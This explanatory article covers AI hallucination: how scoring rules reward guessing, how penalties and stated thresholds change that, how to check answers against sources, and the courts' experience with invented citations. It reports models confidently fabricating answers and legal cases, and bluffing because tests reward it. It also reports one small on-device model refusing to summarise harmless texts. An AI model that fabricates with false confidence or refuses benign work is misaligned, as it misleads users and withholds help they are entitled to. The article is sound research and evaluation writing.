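Some errors have other causes. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing them, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model may also be unable to represent a pattern. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from only the previous two, so they had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", such a model is wrong at least half the time.

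### Tests that reward guessing

Later training removes many of these errors. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right scores $c$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small $c$ is. Developers use these scores to choose training data, designs and algorithms, and a version that guesses more will tend to score higher.

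Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model scores replies to real user requests out of ten. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a flawed guess may still score higher than an admission of uncertainty. Models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

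Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models answer wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. The company's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini did better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Neither model's answers deserved much trust on these questions, since o4-mini was wrong 79% of the time when it answered and GPT-5-mini 57%.

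Reporting calibration next to accuracy doesn't solve the problem. As the article points out, a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The traditional remedy, long used in school exams, is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with a probability $c$ of being right can expect

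$$c - (1-c)L$$

from answering. This is above zero only if $c > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets $L/(1+L) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $0.75/0.25$, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

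An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. When $t = 0.75$, answering gives a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

The rule rewards a model for accurately judging its chance of being right, but can't give it that ability. A model that estimates that chance at 80% when it is actually 70% will answer and lose 0.2 points on average. The model needs a usable internal signal of its uncertainty, such as those that probes and semantic entropy detect.

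Evaluators have usually applied such penalties after the test, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. The model can then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. They want developers to add open rubrics to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent test rewards guessing.

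### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, the team tested this proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered a question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

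The team ran the questions without added instructions, and again with instructions that set the threshold at 0, 50%, 75% or 90%. The table gives each result without the safeguard and then with it. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Plain question: right | Plain question: wrong | Told to guess: right | Told the threshold is 50%: score |
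|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On plain questions, the safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved the score at every threshold.

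At a threshold of 0, guessing carries no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so the team replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in the "told to guess" column come from this different procedure. They show that a second answer can help when guessing isn't penalized, but they aren't evidence that abstaining helps.

Telling the models the scoring rule changed their scores even without the consistency check. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% correct to 46% when told to guess, so the plain accuracy score had understated what it could recall. With a penalty of 1, telling the models about it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction alone helped about as much as the consistency check alone. The check helped more than the instruction for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5,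 and all four models scored best with both.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Some widely read benchmarks now penalise errors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It gives 1 point for a right answer, $-1$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

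Scores have risen a good deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on a scale from $-100$ to 100. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so the model got about 12% wrong.

The board also reports a "hallucination rate", which readers can easily mistake for the share of answers that are false. Its definition is

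$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

Right answers don't appear in the formula at all. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 790 right and 120 wrong. If the other 90 are all abstentions, the same 120 errors produce three very different percentages:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
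|---|---|---|
| all questions | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| answers given | 120 / 910 | 13% |
| questions not answered correctly | 120 / 210 | 57% |

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the 57% figure, but a user deciding how far to trust an answer from Fable 5.2 on questions like these needs the 13% figure.

A low rate can mislead too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest on the board, 4% at its medium setting. Fable 5.2 holds the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% rate, its accuracy is then at most about 65%. At that accuracy, Carbon would answer about 1.4% of all questions wrongly, or about 2% of those it answered. It would make far fewer errors than Fable 5.2 but give at least 14 fewer right answers per hundred questions.

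Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2's results are worth $0.79 - 3 \times 0.12 = 0.43$ points per question. Carbon would beat that with any accuracy above about 49%. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 wins. (This comparison assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when it is told the penalty.)

LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Suppose a model with that rate answered 5% of the questions correctly. It would answer 8% of the remaining 95% wrongly, or 7.6% of all the questions, so about 60% of its answers would be false. Its rate would be low only because it abstained on about 87% of the questions.

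Oddly, the formula can also raise a model's hallucination rate when the model learns more correct answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 50 of the 90 questions it had declined and changed nothing else. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because the same 120 errors would be divided by 160 instead of 210. The rate also affects the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the benchmark has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so the improved model would lose about 0.4 points in the overall ranking.

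All of these figures apply to hard questions that the models answered from memory, without search tools, so the 12% does not estimate how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis had a language model write the original questions from academic and industry sources. The company later removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The current version has 3,000 questions.

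### The cost in lost answers

A model that abstains more will also withhold some right answers, and how many depends on how well it can tell what it knows. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results give some idea of this loss. When Kalai and colleagues told the model to guess, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave when free to abstain, so most of the answers it had withheld were wrong.

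The consistency check was a less precise filter. It removed more than a quarter of Grok 4's right answers, and for Gemini 3 Pro it removed about one right answer for every two wrong ones. Even that ratio is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Better training may reduce the loss. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%, which shows that a model can guess much less often with little loss of accuracy. Google may have changed many other things between the two models, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

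### Questions that have no answer

Another objection is that abstention is a temporary fix, because larger models with web search will eventually know enough not to need it. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions have no available answer. A private person's unlisted birthday is one example. The company says models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

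That reply is right about what is possible, but the open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often answered unanswerable questions anyway. Ordinary benchmarks do little to correct this, since graders need a known answer to mark against. Even if a developer added unanswerable questions, right-or-wrong grading would give zero for both a guess and an abstention, so it would not discourage guessing. Penalizing wrong answers would discourage it, but the score will still reflect little about how a model handles unanswerable questions unless the test includes enough of them.

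### Whether models adjust to stated stakes

Open rubrics are useful only if models respond to them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the SimpleQA experiment, raising the stated threshold made the models abstain more in all cases but one. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. But the models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had refused every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions set 75% as the threshold for answering. The shortfall can be much larger on harder tasks, as in the geometry experiment by Khaitan and colleagues.

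Newer models may do better. About 87% of Fable 5.2's answers on AA-Omniscience were right, so it would score above zero with a penalty of 3 but below zero with a penalty of 9. This comparison is rough because the questions differ from SimpleQA's.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Somebody also has to choose it, and the right choice depends on the use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift can do much more harm than a made-up expansion of PGGB. The experiment sorted replies into right, wrong and abstained, so it had no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 9:00, but check".

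Someone in Smethurst's position could still add "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" to a request for a phone number. The instruction would probably make the assistant abstain more often, but it would not ensure that 90% of the numbers the assistant gave were correct. A developer would have to calibrate the assistant under that instruction to promise that level of accuracy.

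## The view that only a check outside the model settles an answer

One view holds that a claim is reliable only if someone has checked it, and that measuring the model, however well, can't replace the check. Telling an assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure relies entirely on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. Semantic entropy, probes and consistency checks are more sophisticated, but they also measure the model.

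The case for this view starts with errors that a model makes consistently. Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong phone number that the model gives every time, but checking the company's contact page can. The check also shows whether the specific number the caller needs is correct, not just how often the model is right on average, and it still works after the developer updates the model.

Asking the model for proof doesn't help if the model produces the proof too. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 injury lawsuit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more false citations.

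### What each check can catch

Some checks rule out more errors than others when an answer passes them. The strongest rule out nearly every error of a certain kind, but they apply to few of the things people ask assistants.

Machine-checked proof is the strongest of these checks. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The reasoning in an accepted proof is almost certainly correct, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the program can't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is provable. A user who forgets this can get a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend.

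Running code against tests is weaker, because it shows only what the program does with the inputs someone tried. Suppose a program works out a helpline's daily hours by subtracting the opening time from the closing time. It passes every test with daytime hours but gives minus 16 for a helpline open from 22:00 to 6:00. A careful tester would include that case, but no test will reveal that the client wanted lunch breaks left out if the specification doesn't mention them. And if one model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

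Recalculating an answer by hand or in a spreadsheet catches arithmetic errors but not wrong inputs. A reply that gave a helpline's opening time as 8:00 instead of 9:00 would still pass, because its total of 45 hours a week follows correctly from the wrong time.

For most facts, the first useful check is to open the cited source. This catches invented sources, altered quotations and claims that the source doesn't support, but not errors in the source itself, such as scammers' phone numbers in Yelp reviews.

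A second source can catch errors in the first, provided it is independent. Suppose two directories each have the wrong number for 5% of firms. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 0.25% of firms, and they will rarely give the same wrong number for those. If the second directory copies the first, both give the same wrong numbers for the same 5%, so comparing them doesn't reveal the errors.

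Asking another model comes last, because models learn from much of the same text and fetch many of the same pages. Gemini and ChatGPT both gave out Fernando's number, so a user who compared the two might have taken a stranger's number as confirmed. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), whose first author runs a company that sells claim checking, compared two automated checkers, a leading language model and a much cheaper system that only outputs a decision, on 495 claims. Both scored about 73% to 74% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on each kind of claim. Guessing between two options would score 50%.

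The two checkers disagreed on only 75 claims. If their ordinary accuracy was also about 74%, each misjudged roughly 130 claims, including about 90 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, both would have misjudged only about 33 of the same claims. A second model therefore adds some information, but much less than its agreement with the first suggests.

### How retrieval and citations fail

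Retrieval helps by adding relevant text to the model's input and giving the user a link to open. But the model can still include a claim from its training and place a link after it.

The software may also fetch the wrong document, such as the contact page of a firm with a similar name. In law, one wrong digit or name can lead to the wrong case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" whose volume and page number belong to a real but different case, Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

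The document may also be out of date, for example because a company has changed its number or a higher court has overturned a decision. The hardest failure to notice is when a genuine, current source doesn't say what the answer claims. Liu and colleagues describe a brief that cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains nothing on identifying the speaker's defamatory words.

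*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, measures such failures with two tables. In one, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. In the other, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ really supports statement $i$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

The paper's example is an answer with seven citations, four of them accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. An invented statement with no citation and no supporting source lowers neither score, because the scores count only citations and supported pairs.

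Recent results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark based on real use of the AI search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower 2026 scores don't show that the tools got worse.

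A user who checks one answer can't assume the result holds for the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that research on citation accuracy has ignored how much the cited sources change when someone repeats a query.

### Invented cases in court

Legal research is a good test of this view because lawyers must cite their sources, and anyone with the right database can look them up. By 2023, several legal publishers were advertising retrieval-based research tools that they said avoided or eliminated hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a preregistered Stanford study, tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. They did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but much worse than advertised. Both the models and the products have since changed, so these figures are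 out of date.

Newer models have not improved steadily at legal citation. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one such error about 74% of the time, compared with 22% for the GPT-4o version. (Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make both figures too high.)

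Many of these errors reach the courts. A copy of Charlotin's database lists 1,522 cases, the newest from 29 May 2026. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) published an interview with him, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Apart from a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, the database includes only cases where the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fabrications that no judge noticed, and it can't show what share of filings are affected.

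Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". His quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He credits the decline mostly to better models and tools. But the recent figures may still rise, because he seems to add some cases late. The legal software company Vaquill found 2,184 cases on the database's page in October, 662 more than in the May copy. Only about 540 decisions in the quarterly figures date from that period, so more than a hundred of the added cases seem to be older.

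Benjamin Sobel and two co-authors found no spike in invalid case citations across millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Part of their explanation is that humans are bad at citation too. A couple of thousand filings with invented cases would be hard to detect among millions that contain ordinary typing errors.

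A recent case shows what a lookup can and can't catch. In April 2025 the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit that the attorney Arleesha Wilson had brought for a security company. About two weeks after Wilson filed a brief in reply, the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that some of her quotations were not in the opinions she cited. The court couldn't find the four cases either, and gave her until September to supply copies or explain why she couldn't.

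Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law, which she described as copies of every case in her brief. The four cases were not among them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases with different years, different courts or slightly different names. The judge then asked whether she had used AI to draft the brief. She confirmed this and acknowledged that she couldn't find the cases.

The court also found that she had misrepresented the legal significance of seven other cases, and in October 2025 it ordered her to pay $7,500. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension was also for misconduct in other matters, including a roofing dispute that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

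A free search could have exposed the four invented cases before Wilson filed anything. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes one such tool, Citation Lookup, from the non-profit Free Law Project. It finds the case that a citation points to, and a version for developers checks whole briefs against more than 18 million citations. Hicks says the tool only shows that a case exists, so someone would have had to read the seven misrepresented cases to catch the errors.

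Removing the visible sign of an error can leave the error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations but kept the false statements of law.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the reading. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case summaries written by models, and had models with access to legal databases look for the errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its alarms were correct, though a few of the others may have been real mistakes by the original lawyers. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

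GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain without a paid database. A lawyer can use such a checker to decide which citations to look at first, but skipping the ones it passes would be risky.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose someone is preparing a talk for law students on penalties for invented citations, and an assistant supplies this paragraph:

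In Mata v. Avianca, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers $5,000 on 22 June 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not existing law. A public database now lists 1,455 similar decisions.

The user first splits the paragraph into claims that can be true or false separately. The first sentence alone contains the case, the judge, the date, the amount and who had to pay it. Next, the user marks names, numbers, quotations and recent facts, because small changes to these are easy to miss and can make a claim false. The user then checks the marked claims whose failure would matter for the talk, and writes down what happened to each one:

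| Claim | Why marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Castel decided the case on 22 June 2023 | Name, date | Correct, according to Charlotin's entry |
| He fined two lawyers $5,000 each | Number | Wrong: the lawyers and their firm shared one $5,000 penalty |
| "a fabricated opinion is not existing law" | Quotation | Wrong words: Hicks quotes the judge as writing "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" |
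| The database now lists 1,455 decisions | Recent number | Out of date: this was the count on 17 May 2026, and it had reached 2,334 by 23 November |
| AI inventions affect one lawsuit in ten thousand | Number | Not checked, and the database can't support it: remove |
| A serving cart hit a passenger's knee | None | Not checked: unimportant for this talk |

The paragraph gives the correct date and the wrong penalty in the same tone. Each of the three errors the user found is close to the truth, so a quick search for the case would turn up many pages that seem to confirm the whole paragraph. Charlotin's entry and Hicks's article are secondary sources. They are probably good enough for a talk, but a lawyer who wanted to quote the judge in court should read the opinion itself.

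The last two rows matter as much as the others because, without them, a colleague who reuses the paragraph might assume the user had confirmed everything in it. If the colleague were writing about airline safety, the serving cart would be the first thing to check.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Critics of this view object that checking can use up the time the assistant saved. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that anyone impressed by the speed of a model's output should also count the time and people needed to verify it. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and often less famous ones, which are harder to verify. If the lawyer who files a brief doesn't do this checking, it falls to judges, law clerks and the other side's lawyers.

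Checking text still costs more than writing it when both are automated. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), language models wrote false news-style articles and an AI agent checked them. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, but checking it cost an estimated 20 cents or more, mostly for web searches.

The usual reply is that many answers are far easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A lawyer might need an afternoon to find a decision that supports an unusual argument, but only ten minutes to read the relevant pages once an assistant has suggested it. The VEX-Bench figures don't contradict this, because they compare checking an answer with making one up. Someone who wants a true answer should compare the effort of checking it with the effort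 of finding it without the assistant.

Suppose a task takes $w$ hours by hand, checking the assistant's version takes $c$ hours, and there is a probability $p$ that the version fails the check and the user has to start again. Using the assistant saves time on average if

$$c + pw < w$$

Suppose a memo takes five hours to write alone, and a model's draft takes one hour to check and fails 20% of the time. If the user writes the memo alone whenever the draft fails, the expected total is two hours. If checking takes four and a half hours, the expected total is five and a half, which is longer than writing the memo alone.

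*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because skipping the check can cost them more than doing it. Charlotin's database shows that some still skip it. A lookup that costs $10 of a lawyer's time and prevents a $7,500 penalty is worth doing if the chance of that penalty without it is above 1 in 750.

The reply is weakest when the error is an omission. To check the claim that no court has ever accepted an argument, a lawyer has to search for a court that did, which is the original task. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these errors may still cite only real cases and quote them exactly. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can see what is wrong, and gaining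 that knowledge is a large part of the work.

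## Whether confident errors can be told from correct answers

Nobody can check every answer against an outside source, so users and companies need a way to choose which to check. A model's uncertainty can guide that choice only if its wrong answers look less certain than its right ones. The hard cases are confident errors, wrong answers that a model gives with no sign of doubt in its wording or its measured confidence.

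### Errors that repeat

Suppose a helpline changed its number last year, but hundreds of pages in the training text still show the old one. A model trained on those pages may give the old number a probability of 98%. Ten separate samples will all give the old number about 82% of the time, which makes it look as certain as a correct answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all mean the same wrong thing. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, and measured how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

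| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, so a right answer can only tie with it or look less certain. The probe results are more informative because they show that a model's activations can differ between a right answer and an error it repeats every time, but this difference is partly specific to the subject. Probes trained on one question set and tested on the other scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

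*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found that token probabilities can help tell confident errors from correct answers. Among answers with a measured confidence of at least 95%, agreement between samples was barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54 on two models. The entropy of the model's final token probabilities reached 0.73 and 0.69 on the same models. Even when the top token has nearly all the probability, the spread of the remainder carries some information.

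Better models may leave a larger share of errors that repeat. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about level or rose slightly. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning before the answer. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, from 38% to 51%. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also made errors rarer, cutting the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from about 37% to 14%.

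High agreement can be a very poor guide on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, 50 times each. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. (Some of the questions appear to have faulty answer keys, so both figures may be too high.)

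Part of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer on only 56% of the questions. Exact repetition leaves such biases in place, so someone who repeats a question should also change its wording or the order of any options.

### An audit of a model on consumer devices

Repetition is more useful with a weak model, which guesses more often. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers and that runs on the user's device. Such models usually run without server-side moderation, so the user sees whatever the model produces. The team had the same access as any developer and gave the same items to three small open models for comparison.

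The items included trivia and general-knowledge questions, 110 questions with a false premise (such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist), and 150 ordinary questions as a control. They also included 310 harmless texts to summarise, such as emails and news stories.

On the factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and varied little. It separated correct answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. About 68% of the model's factual answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80. The model confidently invented answers to 69% of the false-premise questions and abstained on the rest. Yet it refused to summarise 18% of the harmless texts, while the other three models refused none.

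The team then looked for visible signs that could warn a user of a wrong answer. They took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features of each, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier that used all the features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. None of the features measures whether the content is true, so a user who knew the subject might still notice a mistake.

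No signal from a single answer worked on both trivia and school mathematics. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.68 on mathematics, perhaps because harder problems produce longer answers, but 0.51 on trivia. Comparing five sampled answers worked on both, with AUROCs of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics.

Pandey and colleagues turned this comparison into a rule that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. Their percentages for 103 factual questions correspond to these counts:

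| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the rule | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The rule removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 right ones. About one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong. On 76 false-premise questions, the rule cut the number of confidently made-up answers from 57 to 2.

The samples were small, and the team didn't record which version of Apple's model it tested. The result is good evidence that repeated sampling can help tell errors from correct answers even when a model's stated confidence is useless. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a smaller share of their remaining errors varies from sample to sample.

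### Comparing one model with others

If a model repeats its own error, a different model may still give a different answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a measure on this idea at MIT. They score the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers, where 1 means the same. Then

$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers}$$

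$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \text{average similarity between its answers and other models' answers}$$

The difference, $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$, is the uncertainty that sampling one model misses. Suppose a model always gives the old helpline number, and different numbers have a similarity of 0. The model's own uncertainty is 0. If one of four other models also gives the old number and three give the new one, the total uncertainty is 0.75. If all four give the old number, the total uncertainty is 0.

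The team tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the amount of computation comparable, they drew two answers from each of the five models instead of ten from one. On average, total uncertainty beat agreement within one model on every task. The AUROC rose by 0.13 to 0.15 on questions that combine several facts, questions within a conversation, and translation. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still little better than chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old.

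Gains were smaller on some tasks with many acceptable answers, where two models can disagree even when both are right. A model can also score as uncertain because it has learned something the others haven't.

Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that the easiest way to get a suitable group was to use models trained by different companies. But companies train on much of the same text, and their models can share an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

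$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

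The experiments, on 15 open models, followed the same pattern. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements with one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written judgements instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. (The tests paired each true claim with a false one, so false claims were probably far more common than in ordinary use.)

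The team also describes a check that needs no answer key. The user asks separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that is confidently wrong will accept the false claim and reject the true one, and so pass the check.

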